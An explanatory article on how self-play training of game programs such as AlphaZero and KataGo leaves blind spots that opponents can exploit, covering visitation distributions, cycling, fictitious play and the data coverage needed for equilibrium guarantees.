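# Distribution Shift and the Limits of Self-Play Training

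## How self-play training works

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against copies of itself, either current or saved earlier in training. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, such as winning, rather than from worked examples. Programs trained through self-play have surpassed the best human players at Go and defeated the world champions of the video game Dota 2.

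But such a program learns only about the situations that its own games reach. An opponent who plays in a way the copies never did can lead the game into situations the program has almost no experience of, where it can fail badly no matter how strong its ordinary play is. Explaining how this happens requires some terms from game theory, a fairly exact description of the training loop, and a few rules of Go, since much of the evidence comes from that game.

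### Policies, equilibria and exploitability

A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Take the centre if it is free, otherwise a random free corner" is part of a policy for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A value estimate is a prediction of a game's result from a given position, usually on a scale where a win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In a Go game that cannot end in a draw, a value estimate of 0.8 means a predicted 90% chance of winning.

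Most of these games are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. If White wins at chess, White scores 1 and Black scores −1. The average result that strategy $\pi'$ gets against strategy $\pi$ is $u(\pi', \pi)$, and the best response to $\pi$ is the $\pi'$ that maximizes this average. If someone plays noughts and crosses by always filling the lowest-numbered free square, the best response wins every game, moving first or second, because the opponent's moves are completely predictable.

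A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses are in equilibrium, since every game between them is a draw and neither can improve on that by changing strategy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, also give a looser version, the ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Exploitability turns the same idea into a score for one strategy:

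$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*$$

Here $v^*$ is the value of the game, the result that the deviating side gets when both sides play equilibrium strategies. In noughts and crosses $v^*$ is 0, so the perfect player has exploitability 0 and the lowest-square player has exploitability 1, the highest possible value.

Exploitability measures a player's worst-case performance, which can differ from its playing strength in the usual sense. Ratings reflect how a player does against the opponents it has met. Some games are also non-transitive, so A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program can therefore beat everyone it has been tested against and still lose badly to an opponent playing the best response to it.

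The training distribution is how often each situation occurs in the games used for training. If a chess program's copies always opened by moving the king's pawn, positions from queen's-pawn openings would never occur in its training games. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. This program would encounter it the first time a human opponent opened with the queen's pawn. Coverage is how fully the training games include the situations that matter against other players.

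### One cycle of AlphaZero-style training

The standard example of self-play training is DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how this one algorithm learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, with a separate training run for each game.

Self-play training centres on a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every move and a single value estimate. The network starts with random parameters, so its first outputs are worthless.

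Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search instead of just playing the move the network rates highest. The search examines possible continuations one at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree and includes the new value in the running average of every move along the path. Each pass counts as one visit (papers also write "simulation" or "playout"). AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training, so it examined roughly 800 positions before each choice.

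The network also steers where those visits go. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program on AlphaZero's model. At each step down the tree, the search takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

$V(c)$ is the average value found so far beneath the move, $P(c)$ is the probability the network gave it, and $N(c)$ is the number of visits it has had. The sum counts visits to all the moves available at that point. The search therefore favors moves that have turned out well so far, and moves that the network gave a high probability but that have had few visits.

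The network's probabilities can strongly affect which moves the search examines. Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the network gives the first a probability of 99% and the second 1%. The first move's average value stays at 0.2, and the second move's only visit so far returned 0.1. Under the formula, the search visits the second move again only after about 670 total visits. If the second move is brilliant for reasons that appear only several turns later, a search of 800 visits will barely examine it.

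Search still improves greatly on the raw network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is partly because errors in the network's evaluations tend to cancel when averaged across a large tree. That presumably works only if the errors differ from one position to the next, so averaging would not remove a mistake the network makes about every position of some kind. Plaat (2020) points out in the textbook *Learning to Play* that the search also uses the same model for both sides, so the program prepares for the kind of replies it would make itself.

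Once the search finishes, the program picks a move. In serious play it takes the most-visited move, but in training it picks at random in proportion to the visits each move received, which adds some variety to the games. Training searches also mix random noise into the network's move probabilities for the current position, at a weight of 25% in KataGo, so that the search is more likely to try unexpected moves. Wu noticed in informal tests that the search could still drop a good move suggested by the noise if its first evaluation was poor. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to any move it has tried. For a move with 1% probability in an 800-visit search, the minimum is four. Afterwards KataGo removes those extra visits from the training data unless the move proved good.

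Both sides play on like this to the end of the game, and the rules settle the result $z$ (1, 0 or −1). Each position now comes with a record of how the search divided its visits and of who eventually won. Training adjusts the network to predict both, by reducing the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a q(a)\log p(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a value estimate $v$ that differs from the game's result. The second penalises move probabilities $p$ that differ from the search's visit shares $q$. The last keeps the parameters $\theta$ small, which discourages the network from memorising games. The updated network then guides the next batch of searches, which produce somewhat better games, and the cycle repeats.

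Every searched move gives the network a whole distribution to copy, but the value estimate gets only what Wu describes as one noisy binary result per game. To get more results, KataGo searches most moves quickly, with 100 visits early in training and 200 later, which leaves time for more games. It runs a full search, with 600 visits early and 1,000 later, on a quarter of the turns, and only those turns go into the training data. It also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, so a lost game also provides information about where it was lost.

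Versions of the self-play loop differ in when a new network starts generating games. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a new network first had to win 55% of its games against the current one. KataGo requires 100 wins in 200 games. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest parameters. Where there is a test, the opponent is an earlier version of the same program, so passing it is no evidence of how the network would perform against an unfamiliar opponent.

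### Self-play without search

Tree search needs to compute the result of each move quickly, and it struggles when there are too many moves to consider. Dota 2 is hard to search for both reasons. Two teams of five fight over a map that each side sees only in part, a game takes about 20,000 decisions, and each decision has thousands of options. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent, OpenAI Five, without look-ahead. The network takes the current observation and outputs probabilities over actions, and the agent samples one action.

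This kind of training uses policy gradients. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares the result with the network's value estimate. It makes the actions taken more probable if the result was better than estimated, and less probable if it was worse. OpenAI Five used a version called Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits how far a single update can move the policy. Winning alone was too sparse a signal over so many steps, so the reward also included things like collecting resources.

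AlphaZero's search can find a move the network underrated and add it to the training data. A policy-gradient agent learns about an action only by taking it, so it gets almost no evidence about actions it has nearly stopped sampling. After training, it also has no search to correct a poor initial choice in an unfamiliar situation. As precautions, Berner and colleagues had the latest policy play itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%, and they randomised the characters and their equipment to prepare the agent for the variety of human play.

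### From checkers to KataGo

Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described a program that played as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring of positions after every move, while Beta kept its own fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. After about three losses, Alpha's scoring was changed drastically. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) reported a backgammon network that started from random weights and chose the moves for both sides. A later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced that after three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Within months, AlphaZero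 extended the method to chess and shogi, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate its games. KataGo needed less computing power, producing 4.2 million games in a 19-day main run on at most 28 graphics processors.

Self-play is appealing partly because it needs no human games. Silver and Hassabis note that human knowledge may be expensive, unreliable or missing. Human knowledge can also be wrong. For about 30 years, backgammon experts played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another move, and according to Tesauro, slotting then nearly disappeared from tournaments.

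The other advantage of self-play is that the program always faces an opponent of matching strength. A player learns little from an opponent who is much stronger or much weaker. In self-play both sides improve together, and Plaat argues that this gives the program a curriculum running from easy problems to hard ones, and that this is why AlphaGo Zero trained faster than the original AlphaGo, which had started by learning from human games.

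Dice push backgammon games into many kinds of positions, whatever the players prefer. Tesauro also warned that without dice, a self-play program might explore only a narrow part of the game and settle on "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results" against itself. The random noise in AlphaZero and KataGo partly serves the same purpose as dice.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with no liberties left is captured and comes off the board. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* defines the whole game in ten short rules, and computer Go mostly follows their version.

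Eyes follow from the rules, though the rules don't mention them. An eye is an empty space that a group surrounds. To capture a group with one eye, the opponent fills every outside liberty and then plays in the eye, taking the last liberty. This fails against a group with two separate eyes, because a stone played into either eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye stays open. A group with two eyes is therefore permanently alive. Players call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are on the board. When two opposing groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to capture first, and the number of liberties each group has usually decides the race.

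The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Without it, two players could go on retaking the same stone forever.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own colour borders, and White usually gets 7.5 extra points, the komi, for moving second. Human players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp and Taylor's rules count every stone left on the board, so one dead white stone inside a black area stops Black from scoring any of the empty points connected to it. A program that passes too early can therefore lose a game that human players would score as an easy win. Wu relaxed this rule for KataGo's training games, so that a player need not capture stones inside territory that would stay safe even if the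 opponent moved any number of times in a row.

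## How self-play leaves strategies out of its own data

The visitation distribution describes which positions a self-play program can learn about. It gives, for each position, the probability that a game between two copies of the agent reaches that position. In a game without dice or hidden information, it is

$$d_\pi(s) = \sum_{h \to s}\ \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $h$ is a sequence of moves leading from the start of the game to position $s$, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy plays the $t$-th move in that sequence. The product is the probability of one route to the position, and the sum covers all the routes. The training distribution is a mixture of these visitation distributions, one for each recent version of the agent.

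Because the probabilities of moves multiply, a few unlikely moves make a position very rare. If the only route to a position includes three moves that the agent plays 1% of the time, at most one game in a million reaches it. When a different player takes over one side, the probabilities of half the moves change. That player may make all three unlikely moves on purpose, and the position could then come up in most of their games.

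A policy can become very narrow without looking extreme. If it plays its most likely move 99% of the time, it repeats the same ten-move line in about 90% of games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on chess programs that play without search, measures narrowness by drawing lines of play from a policy and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones. The total approaches 1 within a few draws for a near-deterministic policy, but takes thousands of draws for a policy that spreads its probability over many promising lines.

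Self-play also tends to cover fewer states as training goes on. *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) tracked an AlphaZero-style program on a small game with only 4,257 states. The program reached at most about 1,500 of them (35%) in self-play, and far fewer after learning converged, apart from occasional rebounds caused by exploration. The paper treats this as a strength, since ignoring irrelevant states is how such programs cope with large games. That is fair as long as the program plays a copy of itself, but a different opponent can make the ignored states relevant again.

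### The feedback loop

If the network gives a move a low rating, the agent plays it less often and so collects less evidence that could change the rating. Suppose an agent chooses between two moves with probabilities proportional to exp(value/0.2), and both moves are actually worth 0. If a few unlucky games push the rating of one move down to −0.3, the agent still plays it 18% of the time. If they push it down to −0.9, the agent plays it 1.1% of the time and needs about 17 times as many games to collect the same amount of evidence about it. The agent corrects overrated moves sooner because it plays them often and the results bring their ratings down, so the errors that last are mostly moves rated too low.

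KataGo's documentation describes the same loop in a program with search. If the search consistently undervalues a tactic, all the recent games in the training window reinforce the mistake, and the probability the network gives the move falls to nearly zero. A milder version happens even without a mistake, because the formula that allocates search visits slightly favours the top move even when its rivals have equal values, and repeated training gradually sharpens that preference. KataGo counteracts this by slightly flattening the network's move probabilities before each search.

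The documentation shows three Go positions in which an older KataGo network gave the correct move probabilities of only 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. Under the visit formula, and without added noise, a move with probability $p$ gets its first visit after the search has made roughly $1/p$ visits in total, even if its value is as good as its rivals'. The 0.008% move would therefore need a search of about 12,500 visits, but KataGo's full training searches use at most 1,000.

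Go players noticed such blind spots early. The forum thread *Elf teaches us how to play the black hole vs LeelaZero* (Uberdude, 2018) examines a game between two self-play programs, Facebook's ELF and the open-source Leela Zero. At one point Leela Zero ran about 120,000 playouts on its preferred move for Black and five on the move ELF chose. After ELF played its move, Leela Zero quickly raised its estimate of Black's winning chances from 28.4% to 35.3%. Its network could evaluate the resulting position reasonably well, but its search was very unlikely to choose the move that led there.

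In the same thread, a user called moha explained why more training might not help. Suppose a search of 2,000 or 3,000 visits returns the same answer as the raw network, while 100,000 visits would find something better. Training then pulls the network towards what it already outputs, so nothing changes. Bill Spight objected that this kind of search finds the best move given infinite time. moha replied that this applies to one unlimited search, while self-play consists of many short ones.

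Some blind spots do disappear in later networks. In the same game, a newer Leela Zero network found another of ELF's strong moves within 300 playouts, while a slightly older one did not consider it until 1,000. But according to moha, Leela Zero's training data by then included some games played with ELF's network, so self-play may not have corrected this blind spot on its own.

Self-play programs often resign training games that look lost, to save computing time. If the evaluation was wrong, no game continues long enough to reveal the error. The system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) continues some of these games to estimate how often resigning would have been a mistake. KataGo doesn't resign its training games, but finishes those that look lost with quicker searches that count for less in training.

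### The shared blind spot

In self-play, the opponent doesn't expose such errors, although it gains from every mistake, because both sides use the same network. If the network wrongly rates an attack at −0.9 for the attacker, and so at 0.9 for the defender, the attacking copy avoids the attack and the defending copy takes no precautions against it, so no game result contradicts the rating.

Suppose a plan consists of five odd moves. The network rates each odd move at −0.9 for the player making it and the normal alternative at 0. In fact the whole plan wins against the replies the network would make. With moves again chosen in proportion to exp(value/0.2), the probability of an odd move is

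$$\frac{e^{-0.9/0.2}}{e^{0}+e^{-0.9/0.2}} = \frac{0.0111}{1.0111} \approx 0.011$$

The agent therefore plays the first odd move about 1.1% of the time. It completes the plan with probability $0.011^5$, or about 1.6 times in ten billion games (using the unrounded probability). AlphaZero trained on 44 million chess games, according to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025). At that scale, only about one training run in 140 would contain the plan at all.

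The first odd move is common on its own, with about 110 million examples in ten billion games, but in nearly all of them the agent then goes back to normal play, having at best wasted a move. Most of those games presumably go badly, and the rating of −0.9 may be an accurate average of their results. A value estimate predicts what happens when the current policy plays on, so the network would then be correct about the games in its data and wrong only about what would happen if someone followed the plan through.

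An outsider playing the attacking side can choose all five odd moves deliberately. Each factor of 0.011 then becomes 1, which makes the plan about six billion times more likely. If the defending program makes its usual replies, it loses.

Search can also preserve an error in the network while protecting the program from it. Joshi gives an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In a balanced position, White can advance a pawn into a position that the raw network rates at 0.004, almost exactly even. Its true value for White is about −0.82, close to lost. One move later the network's rating is already −0.34, so a normal search rejects the pawn advance and picks a rook move. The rook move is better, but choosing it keeps the misjudged position out of the training games, so training doesn't correct the network's error. The error can still do harm deep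 in a search tree, where the search may visit a position only once and rely entirely on the raw rating.

### Why random moves seldom become plans

The randomness that AlphaZero-style programs add to their training games works fairly well for finding single moves. If an unexpected move gives an advantage within a few turns of normal play, the search only has to try the move to detect it.

A long plan is much harder to find this way. According to KataGo's documentation, AlphaZero's noise on an empty 19×19 board roughly amounts to choosing about ten legal moves at random and giving each a probability of around 2.5%. Any given move has about a 3% chance of being chosen, so the chance that the noise includes the right move on five turns in a row is about 2.4 in 100 million. The program would still have to play each of those moves.

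The noise applies only to the position currently on the board, so it also doesn't make the later moves of a plan more likely to be searched. If the noise leads the search to try the first unusual move, the search still looks for follow-ups using the network's ordinary probabilities, which almost rule out the second. The search therefore evaluates the first move without the plan that would justify it.

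KataGo's blind-spot moves usually have low probabilities, but most legal moves, many of them pointless, have even lower ones. KataGo therefore spreads half of the noise evenly and concentrates the other half on moves that rank above most others. The developers have not tested this method in a controlled run and call the evidence suggestive. The method makes each blind-spot move more likely to be tried, but self-play must still choose several in a row to carry out a plan.

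The other source of variety, choosing moves in proportion to their visits, often applies only near the start of the game. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four with random choice for the first ten moves. Their plot of how many different positions it visited at each depth bends sharply downwards at move ten.

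Choosing moves at random throughout the game would reach more positions, but it would worsen play and make the results less reliable as training data, since a random blunder near the end can turn a winning position into a recorded loss. Joshi measured part of this trade-off by having Leela Chess Zero play 100 games against itself at each of several levels of randomness. At the lowest level, about 5% of games had a winner, and some games were still identical until shortly before move 30. At a higher level, all the games had diverged by move four, and 58% had a winner. Well-played chess games mostly end in draws, so many of the extra wins probably came from mistakes.

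Replacing 0.2 with 0.4 in the formula raises the probability of each odd move in the five-move plan to 9.5%, and the full plan then occurs about once in 127,000 games. But the agent would also make a move it considers nearly losing on about one turn in ten, if it had such a choice every turn. A short random opening, which *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* uses in roughly half its games, harms play less, but it only changes the starting position. Both copies then play as usual.

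### Unvisited, rare and forgotten positions

A network may play a position badly because the position never came up in training, because it came up too few times, or because the network learned to play it and later lost the skill. The mistakes can look identical, but they need different fixes.

It is hard to prove that a strategy is completely absent from the training games without searching them, though some cases come close. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a Go problem from a Japanese collection of 1713. All the self-play programs the article's author knew of failed on it because of its strange shapes and finely balanced fights. After a week of further self-play, with about 70% of games starting from the problem, KataGo showed a strong overall understanding of it. The network could evidently learn the ideas, so it had most likely failed before because they had hardly ever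 come up in its ordinary games.

Separate training runs can also leave the same gap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, by the research organisation FAR AI, discusses the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening that was a known weakness of earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers trained on hand-made positions to fix it. FAR AI trained another program without those positions, and the weakness appears to have come back. Two programs trained without such positions may therefore agree on a position and both be wrong.

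Rare positions appear in the data too seldom to have much influence. KataGo's 4.2 million games would include about four examples of a position that occurs once in a million games. Each game contributes a single win or loss, and it takes roughly 100 independent results to distinguish a true value of 0.2 from 0. With only four results, the network's estimate mostly comes from ordinary positions that look similar. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says cyclic groups probably appeared in training, but very rarely.

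Giving rare discoveries more weight can help. KataGo assigns about half of its training weight according to how far the search's result differed from the network's prediction, so surprising positions enter the data several times. Its documentation lists this among the larger improvements in its 2020 training run. This weighting cannot add surprises that the search never found.

Forgetting happens because training uses a limited window of recent games. AlphaZero stores positions in a buffer of fixed size, where new positions replace old ones. In the experiment with the Japanese problem, the developers cut KataGo's window roughly in half so that it would learn from new games faster, but a shorter window also discards old games sooner.

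Suppose an agent learns to refute a trap. Both copies stop setting the trap, the games containing it leave the window, and the agent gradually forgets the refutation over later updates. If the network also stops rating the trap as a bad move, the trap returns and the agent learns the refutation again. If the network still rates it low, neither copy sets the trap, even though it would now work.

### Cycling

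Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of the repeating version. An agent that mostly plays rock generates games in which paper wins, so it shifts to paper. Scissors then does best, and after that rock again. Over a full cycle the agent plays each move about a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. At any moment, however, it plays almost only one move, and an opponent who knows which one can beat it nearly every time.

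If the window covers only the latest phase, the agent keeps switching to the move that beats the one it just favored. If the window is long enough to cover whole cycles, the data contains rock, paper and scissors in similar amounts, so no single reply looks much better than the others.

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, tested how the choice of past opponents affects this. They used Connect Four and a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which agents remember the last three rounds. Some agents faced only their latest copy, while others faced past versions drawn evenly from their whole history, evenly from the later half of it, or mainly from the most recent ones.

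The researchers placed 10,000 training games from each of three schemes on a two-dimensional map, where similar games lie close together. When the agent faced opponents drawn evenly from its whole history, its games moved through the map in order, for example from rock-heavy games to paper-heavy ones. When it played only its latest copy, or mostly recent versions of itself, its games jumped around the map erratically. The scheme for choosing opponents therefore changed the distribution of game trajectories, although this evidence is visual and comes from a very simple game.

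They also saved versions of each agent during training and played every pair against each other 30 times:

| Opponents in training | Results against earlier versions |
|---|---|
| Latest copy only | In rock-paper-scissors, beat the version just before, then alternated between winning and losing against older ones |
| Later half of the history | Usually beat versions inside the window, but lost to those just outside it |
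| Whole history, drawn evenly | Beat most earlier versions |

The losses just outside the window are the most direct evidence of forgetting, because the agent had trained against those opponents until they dropped out of it. The same thing happened in Connect Four, which surprised the researchers because better players of that game usually beat weaker ones whatever their style. They suggest Connect Four may have cycles of its own, or the neural networks may introduce them. These results come from one representative training run per scheme, so the exact pattern may vary.

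Keeping old opponents, as population methods do, reduces forgetting, but they can only supply strategies that an earlier version already played. Beating its past versions is also an imperfect measure of an agent's progress. When Hernandez and colleagues compared collections of saved versions in rock-paper-scissors, the collection from an agent trained only against its latest copy did better than the one from an agent trained against its full history. They think the first agent's cycling quickly produced some versions that favoured rock, some paper and some scissors. Together these are enough to form an equilibrium, even though each is easy to beat on its own.

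## What data would guarantee good play against every opponent

The saved versions of the cycling rock-paper-scissors agent formed an equilibrium as a group, even though each one was easy to beat. The strongest theoretical argument for self-play also rests on equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent, so if self-play produced one, it would not matter which opponents the copies had faced in training.

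### The equilibrium guarantee

The argument rests on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, states it for games in the form of a payoff table. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the amount in the cell where they meet. Every such game has a value $v$. If the row player chooses rows with the right probabilities, the average payoff is at least $v$ whatever the column player does. The column player also has a mix of columns that pays out at most $v$ on average. With $\pi^*$ as the row player's mix,

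$$u(\pi^*, \pi') \ge v \quad \text{for every opponent strategy } \pi'$$

This holds even if the opponent plays senselessly or in a way nobody has played before. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright give it as the reason that self-play which reaches equilibrium is safe in two-player games of this kind, though not in games with more players. A strategy close to equilibrium keeps most of the protection. For example, a strategy with an exploitability of 0.02 earns at least $v - 0.02$ on average.

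The guarantee covers only the value of the game. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against an expert, but does no better against a beginner who always picks rock.

The guarantee also depends on defining a strategy strictly, as a rule for every situation, including those that arise only after a very strange move by the opponent. Suppose a Go program plays perfectly in every position that two perfect players would reach, and plays nonsense everywhere else. Its games against itself would look exactly like equilibrium play, but it would not have an equilibrium strategy, and an opponent could beat it by making a move that a perfect player wouldn't.

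### Fictitious play

Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, introduced a simple procedure for finding an equilibrium, which game theorists now call fictitious play. Each player keeps a record of the opponent's past actions, assumes that the opponent will pick at random from that record, and plays the action that does best on this assumption:

$$a_{t+1} = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} u(a, b_s)$$

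Here $b_s$ is the opponent's action in round $s$. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) reports that Brown had the players update in turn, while nearly all later work has them update at the same time. Robinson proved for both versions that, in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies come as close as desired to guaranteeing the value of the game, given enough rounds.

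The average strategy here is the share of past rounds in which a player chose each action. Even when this average is nearly perfect play, the player's latest action can remain very easy to beat. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, describes a rock-paper-scissors example in which both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, then rock seven times, with each run two rounds longer than the one before. After 900 rounds, each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. Picking at random from that record is nearly perfect play, since the best response to it gains only 0.022 per game. But both players then choose rock for the next 61 rounds, so anyone who copied their current strategy instead of their average would lose every game to an opponent who plays paper.

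The UCLA lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* contain an exercise with an even worse outcome. The game is worth about 0.59 per round to the first player. If that player follows Brown's rule, an opponent who knows it can predict every move after the first round and hold the player to zero each time. The player's average frequencies still converge to the optimal mix, but the average is safe only for someone who draws moves from it at random.

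Convergence can also be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the two players' combined exploitability shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so that a tenfold improvement takes at most about 100 times as many rounds. Wang disproved this with a ten-action game that has a rate of only $1/t^{1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that for every whole number $k \ge 2$ there is a game with a rate of $1/t^{1/k}$. In their game for $k=8$, which has 76 actions per player, a tenfold improvement takes about 100 million times as many rounds.

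Ordinary self-play lacks several features of Brown's procedure. An agent that trains only against its latest copy responds to the current strategy instead of the average. For this reason, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024) say in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play would make no progress in rock-paper-scissors. Developers also usually deploy the latest network instead of choosing randomly among all past ones. Using only one network matters less in Go and chess, because turn-based games always have an equilibrium that needs no randomness (Cui and Du, 2022, *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*), which a single network could in principle play.

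A bigger difference is that Brown's players know the whole payoff table. In every round they can compare all their actions, including those nobody has chosen. They can also measure their progress by bounding the game's value. In a three-by-three example in the UCLA notes, 13 rounds are enough to establish that the value, which is 0.5, lies between 0.385 and 0.5. A self-play agent has no payoff table. It estimates payoffs from the games it has played, so its estimates can be poor for actions those games rarely included.

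### The opponent chooses where the game goes

Suppose $e(s)$ is the probability that an agent makes a serious mistake in position $s$. Let $d_{\text{train}}(s)$ be the share of training positions that are $s$, and $d_{\text{opp}}(s)$ the share when the agent plays some new opponent. The visitation ratio compares the two, and its largest value is

$$C = \max_s \frac{d_{\text{opp}}(s)}{d_{\text{train}}(s)}$$

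The agent's average error against the new opponent then satisfies

$$\sum_s d_{\text{opp}}(s)\,e(s) \;=\; \sum_s \frac{d_{\text{opp}}(s)}{d_{\text{train}}(s)}\, d_{\text{train}}(s)\,e(s) \;\le\; C \sum_s d_{\text{train}}(s)\,e(s)$$

If the average error in training is 0.001 and the ratio is 1,000, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

Suppose, as a worst case, that one kind of position makes up a thousandth of the training data, and the agent blunders in all of those positions and nowhere else. Its average training error is 0.001, but the agent will blunder on every move against an opponent who can steer the game into such positions and keep it there.

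An agent can do much better than the bound. If mistakes were equally likely in every position, the error would stay at 0.001 against every opponent. But an opponent looking for weaknesses will seek out the positions where the agent makes mistakes, and these tend to be positions that were rare in self-play.

The five-move plan described earlier was about six billion times more likely against a determined attacker than in self-play. To guarantee an error below 0.1 at the end of that plan, the average training error would have to be below about 2 in 100 billion. If an attacker can reach a position that self-play never reaches, the ratio is infinite and no average training error is low enough to guarantee good play there. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that training measures true mistakes, including those in a blind spot that both copies of the agent share.

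Researchers call ratios of this kind concentrability coefficients. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies* (Pérolat, Piot and colleagues, 2016) derives performance bounds that depend on such a coefficient, the learning error, and how much future rewards count. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that takes the worst case over every sequence of strategies both players might follow. This version stays small only if the training distribution gives enough weight to every state that those strategies could lead to often.

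### What a fixed dataset must contain

With a ratio of 1,000, one particular guarantee fails, but a better algorithm might still learn a good strategy from the same games. Cui and Du asked when any algorithm could do so. They studied Markov games, in which play moves from state to state depending on both players' actions, and assumed the learner has a fixed set of recorded games and cannot play any more.

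With only one agent, the data requirement is modest. A robot learning a route through a building needs data only on the best route, because it can treat every unrecorded route as bad and stay on the one it knows. This caution is not enough against an opponent, because a player can avoid making unfamiliar moves but cannot stop the opponent from making them.

Two small games illustrate the problem. The numbers are payoffs to the row player:

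$$\text{Game A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Game B} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose every recorded game consists of row one against column one, with a payoff of 0. These records fit Game A and Game B equally well. In Game A, always playing row one is optimal, since it earns 0 or 1 and the value of the game is 0. In Game B, the opponent can respond to that strategy with column two and win 1 every time. The row player's best strategy in Game B is to choose each row half the time, which loses 0.5 on average, so always playing row one has an exploitability of 0.5. A single record of row one against column two would show which game is being played, but more records of row one against column one would not.

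The equilibrium of Game B uses all four cells, so the records do not cover it. This leaves open whether data on the equilibrium pair would have been enough. Cui and Du rule that out with another pair of games:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.5 \\ x & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = 0 \text{ or } x = 1$$

The dataset contains every cell except $x$. If $x=0$, the equilibrium is row one against column one. If $x=1$, it is row two against column two. The data include both of these cells, so they cover the equilibrium in either game, but the learner cannot tell which cell it is. Any strategies an algorithm chooses have a combined exploitability of at least 0.25 in at least one of the two games, however many records it has.

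To suffice, the data must include each equilibrium strategy played against every strategy available to the other side. Cui and Du call this unilateral concentration, or more plainly, "unilateral coverage." To confirm that a strategy pair is an equilibrium, a learner has to know what happens when either player deviates alone, but not when both deviate at once. If each side has 100 actions and the equilibrium uses one action per side, 199 of the 10,000 action pairs are enough.

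Cui and Du also prove that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough for all games. The same is true when players take turns. Particular games can still be easier. Someone who already knew the rules of Game A, for example, would need no data.

Liu and colleagues give a turn-based example. The first player announces left, middle or right. The second player then picks a direction and scores 1 for avoiding the announced one or −1 for matching it. If the first player always announces left in training, the second player learns to avoid left. Its replies to "middle" and "right" don't affect its training results, so its strategy is a best response whatever those replies are. If it happens to answer "middle" with middle, it will lose every game to someone who always announces middle, even though it could win every game by avoiding the announced direction.

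In Go, unilateral coverage would mean having data on every position that can arise when one side plays perfectly and the other plays any legal moves. But strong self-play mostly produces games in which both sides play well. As the copies improve, their games move closer to the equilibrium pair, and Cui and Du proved that data covering only that pair is insufficient.

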